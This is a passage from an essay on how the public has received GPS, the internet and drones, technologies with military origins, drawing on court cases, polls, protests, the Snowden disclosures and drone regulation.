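A few people objected to GPS itself. In June 1987 the peace activist Katya Komisaruk broke into Vandenberg Air Force Base in California and wrecked a computer that she associated with the GPS satellites. She wanted to argue in court that the United States could use it to launch a nuclear first strike. Prosecutors persuaded the judge that her motives were irrelevant and said the computer was no longer part of GPS, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Peace Activist Guilty of Wrecking Computer*.

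In May 1992 Peter Lumsdaine and Keith Kjoller broke into a Rockwell factory in Seal Beach, California, and attacked a GPS satellite with an axe. Lumsdaine ran a small group opposed to the Trident nuclear missile, and the two men said the satellite was mainly for guiding military missions and making a first strike possible. In the Los Angeles Times' *Men Arrested in Space Satellite Hacking Called Peace Activists* (1992), a Rockwell spokeswoman compared the attack to wrecking hospital equipment. The newspaper first reported at least $50,000 of damage, and Gizmodo's *That Time Activists Tried to Destroy GPS With an Axe* gives a later estimate of $2 million.

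These attacks came early. In 1992 few civilians had a GPS receiver, and the system was best known for its success in the Gulf War. Opponents had an opening, but no wider movement followed. Obscurity probably protected GPS in those years, and its usefulness, the usual explanation for its acceptance, protected it later. To explain why the satellites were frightening, the activists also had to connect them to nuclear missiles.

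### Governments that built their own systems

Foreign governments had a stronger reason to object, because the United States could degrade or withhold a signal their economies and armies were coming to depend on. Many were also customers, and by the early 1990s the American company Magnavox had sold civilian-grade receivers to more than 60 foreign militaries, according to McLaughlin.

The United States at first opposed Galileo, which Europe planned in order to reduce this dependence. In December 2001 the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers, worried that Galileo's signals would overlap with a new American military signal. Jamming one in wartime could then have jammed the other. The two sides settled the dispute in 2004 by agreeing on separate frequencies for the sensitive signals and a compatible civilian signal. Galileo began offering public services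 in December 2016.

China's concern was more directly military. In March 1996 it fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan to intimidate the island's voters. A retired Chinese colonel later told a Hong Kong newspaper that the army had lost track of two of them and suspected the Americans of interfering with GPS. Nobody has confirmed his account, but it is a common explanation for why China was determined to finish BeiDou, its own satellite system. China launched the first BeiDou satellites in 2000 and completed worldwide coverage in 2020.

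These disputes led to more satellite navigation systems for public use. Most new phones now combine signals from GPS, Galileo, BeiDou and Russia's GLONASS, and few owners know which satellites they are using.

### Objections to tracking

People have objected strongly to others knowing where they are. In the United States, two Supreme Court cases set the main limits on police location tracking.

*United States v. Jones* (2012) concerned a Washington nightclub owner whom investigators suspected of drug dealing. They attached a tracker to a Jeep he drove and followed it for 28 days without a valid warrant. The tracker calculated its position from GPS and sent it to a government computer by mobile phone, producing more than 2,000 pages of data. All nine justices ruled that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Five based their decision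 on the fact that investigators attached the tracker to the car, and the other four on the length of the monitoring.

The five justices' reasoning would not cover tracking that needs no device on a car. The court addressed such tracking in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a robbery case in which the FBI had obtained 127 days of phone company records, with nearly 12,900 entries showing which masts the suspect's phone had connected to. The court ruled five to four that police generally need a warrant for such records.

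The evidence in *Carpenter* came from phone mast records, which can reveal a person's movements without GPS. The justices considered these records an even greater threat to privacy than a tracker on a car, since people carry their phones nearly everywhere. The objection is to the record of someone's movements and to whoever holds it, so the military's ownership of the satellites made no difference to either ruling.

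Armed forces have also bought location data collected by commercial apps. In November 2020 the technology site Motherboard reported that Muslim Pro, a prayer app with nearly 100 million downloads, had sent users' locations to a broker, X-Mode, which sold data to American defence contractors. Muslim groups objected, and the app's owner said it would stop sharing data with the broker. People directed their anger at the app, the broker and the buyers rather than at GPS, which had supplied many of the positions.

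### Jamming and civil aviation

Military activity now also disrupts GPS for civilians. The signal is only about 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> watts when it reaches the ground, so a small transmitter can jam it by drowning it out. In 1994 a Magnavox engineer displayed two home-made jammers, not much bigger than a cigarette packet, that he said could block every civilian receiver within ten miles. Spoofing means sending false signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position. In 1997 McLaughlin still thought spoofing was extremely difficult and hoped no hostile force could do it.

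Interference with GPS is now common near wars, where armies use it to confuse drones and missiles. According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade body, reports of jamming rose by 67 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing by 193 per cent. Recordings from aircraft, which do not depend on how alert pilots are, show the same trend. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026) counted about 1.5 million losses of signal in some 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. IATA estimates that the rate rose from 31 losses per 1,000 flights in 2022 to 59 in 2025 (Telangana Today, 2026).

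GPS interference has eased in at least one country. Latvia recorded 26 disruptions in its airspace in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, but 848 in the first ten months of 2026, 27.7 per cent fewer than in the same period of 2025 (Nozare.lv's *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā desmit mēnešos samazinājies par 27,7%* (2026)). Latvia's aviation agency says the disruptions do not endanger flights, because aircraft carry other navigation systems.

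A crash in New Mexico has raised questions about that reassurance. On 14 May 2026 a medical plane flew into a mountainside while the US military was jamming GPS in the area, and all four people on board died. ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026) reports that the aviation authorities had warned pilots of the jamming in advance. An air traffic controller persuaded the military to stop jamming, then allowed it to resume after the pilots said they could see the airport and would land by sight. Investigators have not yet determined the cause of the crash.

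Complaints about GPS jamming have come mainly from airlines and regulators, who want governments to protect the signal. Passengers rarely notice when their aircraft loses it.

### GPS-guided bombs

Perhaps people accept GPS only because they do not know about its military uses. No well-known survey seems to have asked users whether they know that GPS guides bombs, or whether knowing would change their opinion. Governments have not hidden these uses. NATO lists GPS with duct tape and aviator sunglasses among its members' proudest contributions to daily life, and mentions tracking missiles as well as pizza deliveries.

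On 7 May 1999 an American aircraft dropped five GPS-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The bombs went to the coordinates they were given, but American planners had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency. Crowds in China threw stones at American diplomatic buildings, and their anger was at the United States and NATO rather than at satellite navigation. This is weak evidence of how GPS users would react, because few people in those crowds would have owned a receiver.

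An experiment like Baron and Herzog's on nuclear weapons and nuclear energy would also work for GPS, but the result is hard to predict. Some users might think worse of the system after reading about GPS-guided bombs, while others might think better of it because accurate bombs can destroy a target with fewer explosions and fewer deaths nearby.

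## Did the internet escape its military origins?

The US armed forces still run GPS, but by the time most people heard of the public internet, the military had no part in running it, and phone companies and start-ups sold access to it as a civilian service. The military link seemed to return in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents showing how much internet traffic the agency collected. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and a serving general or admiral runs it. The leak therefore offers a rough test of how people react when a familiar civilian technology turns out to have a military use.

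### What ARPANET was for

The Defense Department paid for ARPANET through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). In 1966 Robert Taylor, who ran the agency's computing office, had three terminals, each connected to a different ARPA-funded computer with its own commands. Taylor asked for money to link the machines, and ARPA's director gave him a million dollars. The network made its first connection on 29 October 1969, between the University of California, Los Angeles and the Stanford Research Institute.

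*A History of the ARPANET* (1981), written for DARPA by Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that built the network, gives two aims for the project. They were to learn how to connect computers of different makes and to make research more productive by sharing them. Computer centres were each writing their own programs, and ARPA estimated that this duplication more than doubled the national cost of software. The project was unclassified, but ARPA expected military command centres to adopt the technology.

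The common claim that the Pentagon built ARPANET to keep communications working after a nuclear attack comes from confusing two projects. Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US Air Force, designed a separate network for that purpose in the early 1960s. The telephone system depended on a few switching centres, so a handful of bombs could disable it. Baran proposed a mesh of stations with no centre. Computers would cut each message into blocks, and the stations would pass each block along whatever route still worked.

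Nobody built Baran's network. Larry Roberts, who managed ARPANET, learned from Baran's reports how to route blocks of data, and drew on similar work by Donald Davies in Britain. But Roberts wanted ARPANET for sharing computers. The Internet Society's *A Brief History of the Internet* (1997), which several of the network's builders wrote, calls the story linking ARPANET to nuclear war a "false rumor".

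The story that the network was designed to survive a nuclear war is closer to the truth about the internet than about ARPANET. In the 1970s ARPA wanted to join ARPANET to radio and satellite networks that forces in the field could use. Vint Cerf, who designed the common rules for these networks with Bob Kahn, recalled that survivability then became a concern again (Cerf (2019), *When the words Internet was design to survive a nuclear war appeared*). In one test, his team put radios in aircraft of the Strategic Air Command, which operated America's nuclear bombers, then deliberately broke ARPANET into pieces and rejoined them through the radios (Cerf (2009), *ARPAnet and nuclear survivability*).

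New users learned from a popular story that the internet came out of planning for nuclear war, and people kept signing up. The magazine American Heritage told a version of the story in 1995, and a widely copied online history by the novelist Bruce Sterling opened with it. The internet's link to nuclear war was mostly imagined, unlike the link between reactors and the bomb. But if association alone caused a backlash, believing in the link would have been enough to put people off.

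### Protests against defence computing

Students were protesting against military research on some of the campuses where ARPANET began. In April 1969 protesters at Stanford demanded an end to classified, chemical warfare and counterinsurgency research at the Stanford Research Institute, and 8,000 students and staff voted to commend them. The institute received the network's first message only six months later, as the historian Roy Rosenzweig points out in *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers*.

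The Cambridge Project drew opposition to defence computing itself. It was a Defense Department programme to give behavioural scientists at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) a shared computer laboratory (Bruck, *The Cambridge Project*, September 1969). J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had earlier run ARPA's computing office, helped to start it. Radicals said it would help the government suppress national liberation movements, and a news report in the Encyclopedia of Anti-Revisionism On-Line describes a rally of 300 people against it. Harvard cut its official ties with the project, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Campus Rocked by Politics of War*. In 1971 most people had forgotten the project, but it was still receiving $1.5 million a year from the Defense Department (Lennihan (1971), in *Social Science for Social Control?*).

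Student protests at the University of Illinois helped keep ILLIAC IV, a supercomputer funded by ARPA, off campus. In January 1970 the student newspaper reported that the Pentagon would use the machine for work on nuclear weapons. After protests that spring, the university gave up its plan to house it. The computer went to a NASA centre in California, and researchers then used it over ARPANET. In August 1970 four opponents of military research bombed a University of Wisconsin building that contained the Army Mathematics Research Center, killing a physicist who did not work for the center.

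These campaigns were mainly about the Vietnam War and universities working for the Pentagon, but there was a separate controversy over surveillance. In 1970 a former army captain, Christopher Pyle, revealed that the army was keeping files on civilians' political activities. About 1,000 investigators and undercover agents were sending in reports, and details of lawful meetings were going into computers, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Surveillance Scene Everyone Must Know* (1970). The broadcast *Surveillance* estimated that the army had dossiers on 25 million people. Under pressure from the Senate, the army promised to stop the surveillance and destroy the files.

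On 2 June 1975 the NBC reporter Ford Rowan told viewers that copies of the army's files on civilians had survived, and that the military was sharing them with the CIA and the NSA over a new computer network, ARPANET. The Pentagon denied it. In *Yasha Levine's Surveillance Valley*, a later discussion on an internet history mailing list, one participant doubted that anyone would have sent active intelligence files over ARPANET, because such databases were classified. That objection is weaker for old files on protesters than for current military intelligence. The public evidence shows that the army had computerised files on civilians, but not that anyone sent them over the network.

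That December the journalist Tad Szulc warned in *The Washington Monthly* that ARPANET could serve domestic intelligence (discussed in Gizmodo, 2015). No movement against the network followed. ARPANET had only 57 switching nodes in July 1975, and Rosenzweig notes that *The New York Times* mentioned the internet just once before 1988. Like GPS in its early years, the network was too obscure for most people to oppose. Congress was more concerned with the intelligence agencies than with the network, and in 1978 it required them to get court orders for most intelligence wiretaps inside the United States.

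### How civilians took over

The military tightened its control of ARPANET before the network became civilian. In July 1975 ARPA handed it to the Defense Communications Agency, which allowed only government business on it. Universities without defence contracts could not join. In 1979 graduate students at Duke University responded by creating Usenet, a system for exchanging messages between computers over telephone lines, which they described as a "poor man's ARPANET".

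The network then changed hands in stages:

- On 1 January 1983 ARPANET adopted TCP/IP, the rules that Cerf and Kahn had designed to let separate networks exchange data. The Defense Department published them, so anyone could build a compatible network without its permission.
- Later in 1983 the department began moving its own sites to a separate network, MILNET. When it finished in 1984, MILNET had taken 68 of ARPANET's 113 nodes, and only a few controlled gateways connected the two.
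- In 1986 the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, opened NSFNET to link its supercomputer centres. Universities moved to it, and the Pentagon shut ARPANET down in 1990.
- In April 1995 the foundation closed NSFNET's main lines, and commercial companies took over the traffic. They had been building their own networks because the foundation restricted business use.

The military left because it wanted its own traffic away from students and hackers, not because the public wanted it to leave. Rosenzweig observes that the MILNET split made the Pentagon less nervous about what everyone else sent over ARPANET. But the split also separated the internet from its military sponsor before the public arrived. The World Wide Web, which made the internet easy for ordinary people to use, came from CERN, a physics laboratory in Switzerland.

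Nuclear power had no such break from the military at the start, since the US Atomic Energy Commission was promoting reactors while building bombs. A change to civilian ownership may help a technology such as the internet avoid backlash, but it isn't necessary. The public accepted GPS while the air force still ran it.

### The Snowden disclosures

Snowden's documents showed that the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including who called whom and when. Through another programme, PRISM, it obtained emails, chats and files from nine companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple, under a law that allows it to target foreigners abroad. The agency and its British counterpart also tapped cables between the overseas data centres of Google and Yahoo.

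Opinion moved against the programmes, but slowly. The Pew Research Center asked Americans about them several times.

| Date | Question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Tracking phone records to investigate terrorism | 56% | 41% |
| July 2013 | Government collection of phone and internet data | 50% | 44% |
| January 2014 | Government collection of phone and internet data | 40% | 53% |

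Party loyalty affected opinions of NSA surveillance. In 2006, when George W. Bush was president, 37 per cent of Democrats told Pew that it was acceptable. In June 2013, under Barack Obama, 64 per cent of Democrats said so, while Republican acceptance had fallen from 75 to 52 per cent. Pew described different programmes in the two polls, which explains some of the change but not why the parties moved in opposite directions.

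Fewer people changed their behaviour. In a Pew survey of 475 adults in the winter of 2014–15, 87 per cent had heard of the surveillance programmes. Of those, 34 per cent had taken at least one step to hide information from the government, such as changing privacy settings or avoiding certain apps. More than half of the sample thought it would be hard to find tools that would give them more privacy, so some people may have done nothing out of resignation.

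People can exaggerate when describing their own behaviour, so researchers also looked at records of what people read and searched for. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Visits fell suddenly in June 2013, by 20 to 30 per cent according to published summaries, and then kept declining. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in the United States and 40 of its trading partners. Searches fell most for terms people rated as both personally embarrassing and likely to interest the government. Neither study could compare the same people with and without the disclosures, so other events could account for part of the change. Sören Preibusch tracked the use of privacy tools and found that interest rose with the news coverage and soon faded.

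Some apparent refusals were small or had another cause. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that does not track users, went from under 2 million searches a day to about 3 million within weeks, but Google was handling more than 3 billion. Use of Tor, software that hides who is visiting a website, multiplied in August and September 2013, but researchers traced most of that rise to a network of infected computers that received instructions through it.

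Facebook, one of the companies in the PRISM documents, grew from 1.15 billion monthly users in June 2013 to 1.32 billion a year later. The number of internet users worldwide rose from about 2.6 billion in 2013 to about 6 billion in 2025. This growth does not prove that people were content, because by 2013 many needed the internet for work, banking or school. Giving it up was much harder than doing without a home computer had been when Bauer compared computers with reactors.

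Governments could refuse particular suppliers more easily. Germany ended a contract with the American phone company Verizon in 2014, and Brazilian officials linked their rejection of Boeing's fighter aircraft to American spying. One American think tank forecast that the country's cloud computing companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. But sales at Amazon's cloud division, the largest, rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016.

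### Courts, laws and encryption

The strongest reactions came from legislators, judges and engineers. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the bulk collection of phone records. In June President Obama signed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies and required the NSA to get a court's approval to request them for particular targets. The NSA later abandoned this smaller programme too. PRISM survived because it rested on a different law, which Congress renewed in 2018 and 2024.

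Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to a country where the NSA could read it. In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, an agreement that more than 4,000 companies used to send personal data to the United States. It struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2020, partly because Europeans had no effective way to challenge American surveillance. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion over its transfers. The EU and the United States then made a third agreement, which the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025. Data kept flowing throughout, as companies used contracts instead while the governments negotiated.

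Encryption affected far more people than either set of rulings. HTTPS scrambles data between a website's server and the reader's browser, so someone tapping the cable sees only which site the reader visits. In 2013 Google hurried to encrypt the links between its data centres, and the following year the engineers who write internet standards formally classified mass monitoring as a kind of attack. Firefox loaded roughly a quarter of web pages over encrypted connections in late 2013 and about four-fifths by 2020. In 2016 WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption for a billion users, so that only the sender and the recipient can read a message.

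HTTPS protects data from cable taps but not from PRISM, because companies can still hand over the data they store. Snowden's disclosures were one of several reasons HTTPS spread. Google began favouring encrypted sites in its search results, and Let's Encrypt, which its founders had started planning in 2012, before the disclosures, gave websites the certificates they need for free.

Encryption let people who objected to surveillance keep using the internet. Companies added most of it, often without users noticing. People who opposed a nearby nuclear power station had no similar technical fix that would make it acceptable to them.

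### Did the military character ever leave?

The journalist Yasha Levine thinks the internet never stopped being a military technology. *Surveillance Valley* (2018) opens a chapter on domestic spying with the 1975 NBC report and links ARPANET to the Pentagon's wartime effort to collect data on insurgents and predict unrest. On this view, the surveillance Snowden exposed was the network's original purpose rather than an abuse of it.

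Some of the history supports Levine. In an interview with DARPA (2007), Stephen Lukasik, who ran the agency in the early 1970s, recalled that Licklider had joined to work on command and control, the systems through which officers direct forces. Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill, who wrote a history of the computing office commissioned by the Defense Department, also trace ARPANET to command and control. Katie Hafner and Matthew Lyon, in the best-known popular history, insist that the builders' intentions were peaceful, but the people who approved the budget may have had different motives.

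Other historians emphasise the users. Michael and Ronda Hauben credit the graduate students who wrote the network's rules in open, informal notes and those who built Usenet. Email, which ARPA had not planned, made up three-quarters of ARPANET's traffic by 1973, and Bolt Beranek and Newman called its popularity the programme's biggest surprise. Rosenzweig thinks both the Cold War and the protest culture of the 1960s shaped the network. He also criticises Paul Edwards, whose view is close to Levine's, for never making clear how computers would differ today without defence money.

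Levine's argument has the same weakness, because the NSA did not need a military-designed network to collect private messages. From 1945 to 1975, in an operation called SHAMROCK, private telegraph companies gave the agency and its predecessors copies of most telegrams leaving the United States. PRISM similarly collected data that companies already held for their own purposes.

Tor is the hardest case for the idea that people reject technology because the military made it. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory invented its method in the 1990s to hide what government staff were doing online. They needed civilians to use it too, because a network that carried only government traffic would have identified its users as government staff. Levine treats this history and Tor's continued federal funding as reasons for suspicion. Snowden knew the history and used Tor anyway, as did many people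 angry with the NSA.

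## Why are some drones accepted and others opposed?

Tor's users could judge the tool separately from the navy that invented it, and drones can help show whether the wider public does the same. Many people heard of drones as weapons before they saw civilian ones, but people who oppose one use of drones often support another, sometimes in the same survey. They object to killing, surveillance, nuisance and foreign control, and each concern has drawn different opponents and led to different rules.

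### Missile strikes

In 2012 the Pew Research Center asked people in 20 countries whether they approved of American missile strikes from "pilotless aircraft called drones" on extremists in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. The United States was the only country where a majority approved, at 62 per cent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Pew's *Majority of Americans Support U.S. Drone Campaign* (2012) reports that more than half disapproved in 17 countries, including 90 per cent in Greece, 89 per cent in Egypt and 75 per cent in Japan.

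American approval of drone strikes held fairly steady, at 56 per cent in February 2013 and 58 per cent in May 2015, while disapproval rose from 26 to 35 per cent. Pew Research Center's *Public Continues to Back U.S. Drone Attacks* (2015) shows that Republicans approved by 74 to 22 per cent in 2015 and Democrats by 52 to 39. But 48 per cent of Americans were very concerned that the strikes endangered civilians, according to The Express Tribune's *Despite hostage deaths, majority of Americans still support drone strikes in Pakistan* (2015). The question's wording probably raised approval, since it described the targets as extremists and didn't mention anyone else the missiles might hit.

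Approval also depended on who was responsible for the strikes. In a March 2013 Pew Research Center survey in Pakistan, 5 per cent approved of American drone strikes on extremists and 68 per cent disapproved. When the question described drone strikes on the same targets carried out together with Pakistan's government, approval rose to 21 per cent and opposition fell to 38 per cent.

American opponents of the strikes protested at places such as Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews fly armed drones over other countries by satellite link. They did not campaign against the camera drones that shops began selling in the same years.

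### Rescue, policing and deliveries

Polls show that public support for domestic drones depends heavily on their purpose. Monmouth University (2013) telephoned 1,012 Americans that July and asked whether they supported or opposed several uses of drones by law enforcement.

| Use in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| "to help with search and rescue missions" | 83% | 11% |
| "to control illegal immigration on the nation's border" | 62% | 30% |
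| Armed drones in hostage situations | 52% | 38% |
| Armed drones to patrol the border | 44% | 49% |
| "to issue speeding tickets" | 21% | 72% |

Adding weapons to border drones cut support by 18 percentage points. But people did not object only to weapons, since unarmed drones that issue speeding tickets were much less popular than armed drones in a hostage crisis. The results had hardly changed since the previous summer, when Monmouth University (2012) also found that 67 per cent supported using drones to track down runaway criminals.

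In a 2013 poll, 60 per cent of people had heard "some" or "a great deal" about American military drones overseas, compared with 47 per cent for police drones at home. If the military use had put people off drones themselves, support for rescue drones should have been lower.

Public support for police drones depends heavily on how the question is worded. When RTI International, a research institute, surveyed more than 2,000 Americans in March 2013, 63 per cent supported using drones to fight crime. Miethe, Lieberman and colleagues (2014), in *Aerial Drones, Domestic Surveillance, and Public Opinion of Adults*, asked instead about surveillance in open public places. Support was 28 per cent for surveillance by state and local police, 33 per cent for a federal agency, 14 per cent for a business and 13 per cent for private citizens. The two samples differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain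 the 35-point gap in support for police use.

Europeans make similar distinctions between uses of drones. Stolz, Papenfuß and colleagues asked 2,998 people in six countries to score uses of civilian drones from 1 to 7 (*Harmonized Skies*, 2024). Public uses, such as disaster relief, research and medical transport, averaged 5.62, while private and commercial uses, such as parcel delivery and hobby flying, averaged 4.53. In a German YouGov survey published by the aerospace industry association BDLI (*Was denken die Deutschen über Advanced Air Mobility?*, 2022), 85 per cent favoured drones for disaster relief, 55 per cent for parcel delivery in the countryside and 39 per cent for parcel delivery in big cities.

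People can worry about drones and still support some uses of them. *Public remain wary of drones as incidents continue to rise* (2018), published by the air traffic service NATS, reports that almost 80 per cent of the 1,000 British adults Ipsos MORI surveyed for NATS had concerns about privacy, and 80 per cent supported drones for the emergency services. In group discussions that the UK government organised, participants thought ordinary members of the public were the most likely to cause accidents, because they knew little about the rules.

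### Does the word "drone" matter?

Manufacturers worried that the word "drone" would make people think of missile strikes, so they preferred "unmanned aerial vehicle" (UAV) or "unmanned aerial system" (UAS). The American Civil Liberties Union used "drones" because it was the word people would most readily understand (Stanley, 2013, *"Drones" vs "UAVs"*). Hospitals had similarly guessed that the word "nuclear" would put patients off when they dropped it from the name of MRI, but researchers tested whether the name "drone" affects people's reactions.

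Clothier, Greer and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Perception and the Public Acceptance of Drones*, surveyed Australians twice. The name used for drones had a minimal effect on how risky or acceptable people found them. Respondents thought drones were about as risky as piloted aircraft, and their attitudes were neutral, probably because they knew little about drones. Their main worries included military use, privacy and misuse by terrorists.

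PytlikZillig, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *A Drone by Any Other Name*, tested the name against other influences. They recruited 877 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for paid online tasks, 576 of them in late 2014 and 301 in late 2015. Each person read a short scenario about an organisation exploring a use for the aircraft. The researchers randomly varied five things:

- the name (drone, aerial robot, UAV or UAS)
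- the purpose (sampling water, helping businesses with tasks such as deliveries, or detecting crime)
- the operator (the US government or a private company)
- how far a computer controlled the aircraft
- whether the text stressed gaining a benefit or preventing a harm

People then rated their support from 1 to 7. Leaving out the name and the degree of computer control, which had no clear effect, the researchers' model predicts:

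*support* = 5.26 − 1.36*S* − 0.58*E* − 0.26*C* − 0.23*B*

*S* is 1 if the drone's purpose is security and 0 otherwise. *E* (an economic purpose), *C* (a company as operator) and *B* (a text that stresses benefits) are coded the same way. A government drone that samples water to detect pollution scores 5.26. A company drone that watches for crime scores 3.64, below the neutral point of 4, and most of the difference between the two scores comes from the purpose.

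Replacing "drone" with "UAV" changed support by 0.04 points, "aerial robot" by 0.09 and "UAS" by −0.18, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. This was despite a large difference in familiarity, as 92 per cent of participants had heard of drones and only 33 per cent of aerial robots. PytlikZillig and colleagues suggest that people translate the unfamiliar terms into "drone". If so, an industry campaign to change the word would achieve little.

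The experiment shows that a new name does not improve opinion of civilian drones. Because none of its scenarios mentioned war, it does not show whether a reminder of missile strikes would change opinion. Baron and Herzog's method would test that.

The operator's small effect is surprising given the polls. UCP Knowledge Network's *Insights into Drone Acceptance and Best Practices to Enhance Legitimacy* summarises a review of 34 European articles that describes the type of operator as decisive, with fire brigades far more acceptable than private firms. The American scenarios compared only "the U.S. government" with "a private U.S. company", and people can trust or distrust either. Participants' support had a correlation of 0.52 with how trustworthy they thought the operator was. But they rated trustworthiness after reading the scenario, so some may have trusted the operator because they liked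 what it was doing.

### Warrants, registration and remote identification

Fear of surveillance led to laws before most Americans had seen a civilian drone. *A third of US public fears police use of drones* (Lowy, 2012) reported that in September 2012 more than a third of Americans feared for their privacy if police began flying drones like those used to spy on the country's enemies. In February 2013 Seattle's mayor cancelled the police department's drone programme after residents objected. The next month Senator Rand Paul spoke for nearly 13 hours to demand that the government say whether the president could kill an American on American soil with a drone.

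In 2013, 43 states considered bills or resolutions on drones, and 13 passed laws. Florida, Idaho, Illinois, Oregon and Tennessee generally required police to get a warrant before using drones, with exceptions for emergencies, and Virginia stopped most police use for two years. In a Monmouth University poll that year, 76 per cent wanted police to need a warrant and 14 per cent wanted police to decide for themselves. Aviation Today (2013) reported that even the Aerospace States Association, which promotes the industry, advised states to consider a warrant requirement.

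These laws are the best evidence that the military use of drones affected their civilian use. In 1989 the Supreme Court had allowed police to look into a suspect's greenhouse from a helicopter without a warrant, and most of the new laws did not restrict helicopters. Legislators had a practical reason to treat drones differently, since a cheap aircraft can watch far more people for far longer. But the laws were passed during a national argument about targeted killing, which suggests that the drones' military image also contributed to them.

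Some states restricted private drone owners instead. PytlikZillig and colleagues describe a Texas law that stopped the public from using drones to observe businesses, after an environmental activist caught a meat-processing plant dumping blood into a river. California restricted flights over private property because photographers were flying drones near celebrities' homes.

Federal rules addressed a different worry, collisions with aircraft. In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required owners to register any drone weighing more than 250 grams. A hobbyist, John Taylor, persuaded an appeals court in 2017 that the agency had no power to apply the rule to model aircraft, but Congress restored it that December.

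Registration helps only someone who can read the number on the aircraft, so the FAA added remote identification, a kind of digital number plate, and began enforcing it in March 2024. The drone broadcasts an identifying code, its position and height, and the position of the pilot or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick this up, but only the authorities can match the code to a name. A drone owner argued that the rule amounted to tracking pilots without a warrant, and a federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2022. The rule helps people find out whose drone is overhead, but the signal does not reveal what the camera is recording.

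### Police drones

Police forces adopted drones despite the laws of 2013. In 2018 the police in Chula Vista, California, began sending them from rooftops to emergency calls, where they often arrived before any officer. Other cities copied the method, known as "drone as first responder", and in 2025 the FAA began approving such programmes much faster.

Sending a police drone to an emergency is a popular use, but the drone may film many homes on the way, which is unpopular. In Chula Vista a newspaper publisher sued for a month of footage, and in December 2023 a state appeals court ruled that the police could not withhold all of it as investigative records. Trust was already limited in 2013, when 44 per cent of Americans in a Monmouth University poll were confident that their local police would use drones appropriately and 51 per cent were not.

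### Lights over New Jersey

In November 2024 people in northern New Jersey began reporting large drones at night, some of them near Picatinny Arsenal, a military research site. A congressman claimed an Iranian "mothership" off the coast had launched them, which the Pentagon denied. By mid-December the FBI had received about 5,000 tips and considered roughly 100 of them worth following up. Federal agencies said people had been seeing lawful commercial, hobby and police drones, as well as aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. The FAA banned drone flights over parts of the state for a month.

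Officials could not easily calm people, partly because remote identification works only for drones and cannot explain other lights in the sky. The lights had several of the qualities that make a risk seem unknown, and no operator came forward. In January 2025 the White House said that the FAA had authorised the drones "for research and various other reasons", but it did not say who had flown them.

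People in New Jersey mostly demanded that the government identify the aircraft or shoot them down. Nobody started a serious campaign against estate agents' camera drones or police rescue drones. Congress responded in December 2025 by letting trained state and local police disable threatening drones, a power that until then had belonged almost entirely to federal agencies.

### Delivery noise

Surveys find that noise ranks near the bottom of people's concerns about drones. In the six-country study by Stolz and colleagues, it ranked lowest of ten concerns and privacy ranked highest. But only 19 per cent of those participants had flown a drone, 18 per cent had no experience of drones, and few people anywhere live under a delivery route.

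People who live under drone delivery routes often complain. In the Canberra suburb of Bonython, residents organised against a 2018 delivery trial by Wing, a sister company of Google. Wing developed a quieter aircraft, and a parliamentary inquiry followed. In College Station, Texas, Amazon asked in 2024 to raise its limit from about 200 flights a day to 469. Residents and the mayor objected to the noise, and Amazon closed the site the following year. Both are civilian companies delivering goods such as coffee and toothpaste, and the objections would have been much the same if drones had never been used as weapons.

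Residents' objections to drone noise have some experimental support. *Drone‐Assisted Organ Transport*, a medical review, cites an experiment in which adding a hovering drone to a quiet setting raised annoyance from 2.3 to 6.8 on an 11-point scale. Households that order nothing still hear their neighbours' deliveries. The review also describes a "Not Over My Own Home" effect, in which people approve of drones in general but not of flights above their own houses.

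### Chinese-made drones

The American government's strictest restrictions on drones are based on where the manufacturer is located. DJI, based in Shenzhen, China, makes most of the civilian drones that Americans fly. Officials fear that DJI could send the drones' images and locations to the Chinese government, or a software update could disable the drones. DJI denies sharing customers' data without their consent.

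The restrictions spread from soldiers to shops:

- In 2017 the US Army told its units to stop using DJI drones.
- In December 2020 the Commerce Department limited American exports to the company, citing its role in surveillance in China.
- In December 2023 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Chinese drones.
- In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made models for sale, whatever their country of origin, and then exempted some of them. Owners could go on flying the drones they had.

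Ordinary users did not ask for the restrictions on Chinese drones. When Florida made its public agencies stop using them in 2023, police and fire officers complained that the approved replacements cost more and worked less well. Farmers who spray crops from the air made similar complaints about the federal rules. As with GPS and Galileo, a government feared dependence on a foreign supplier, while the customers wanted to keep a product they liked.

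### The war in Ukraine

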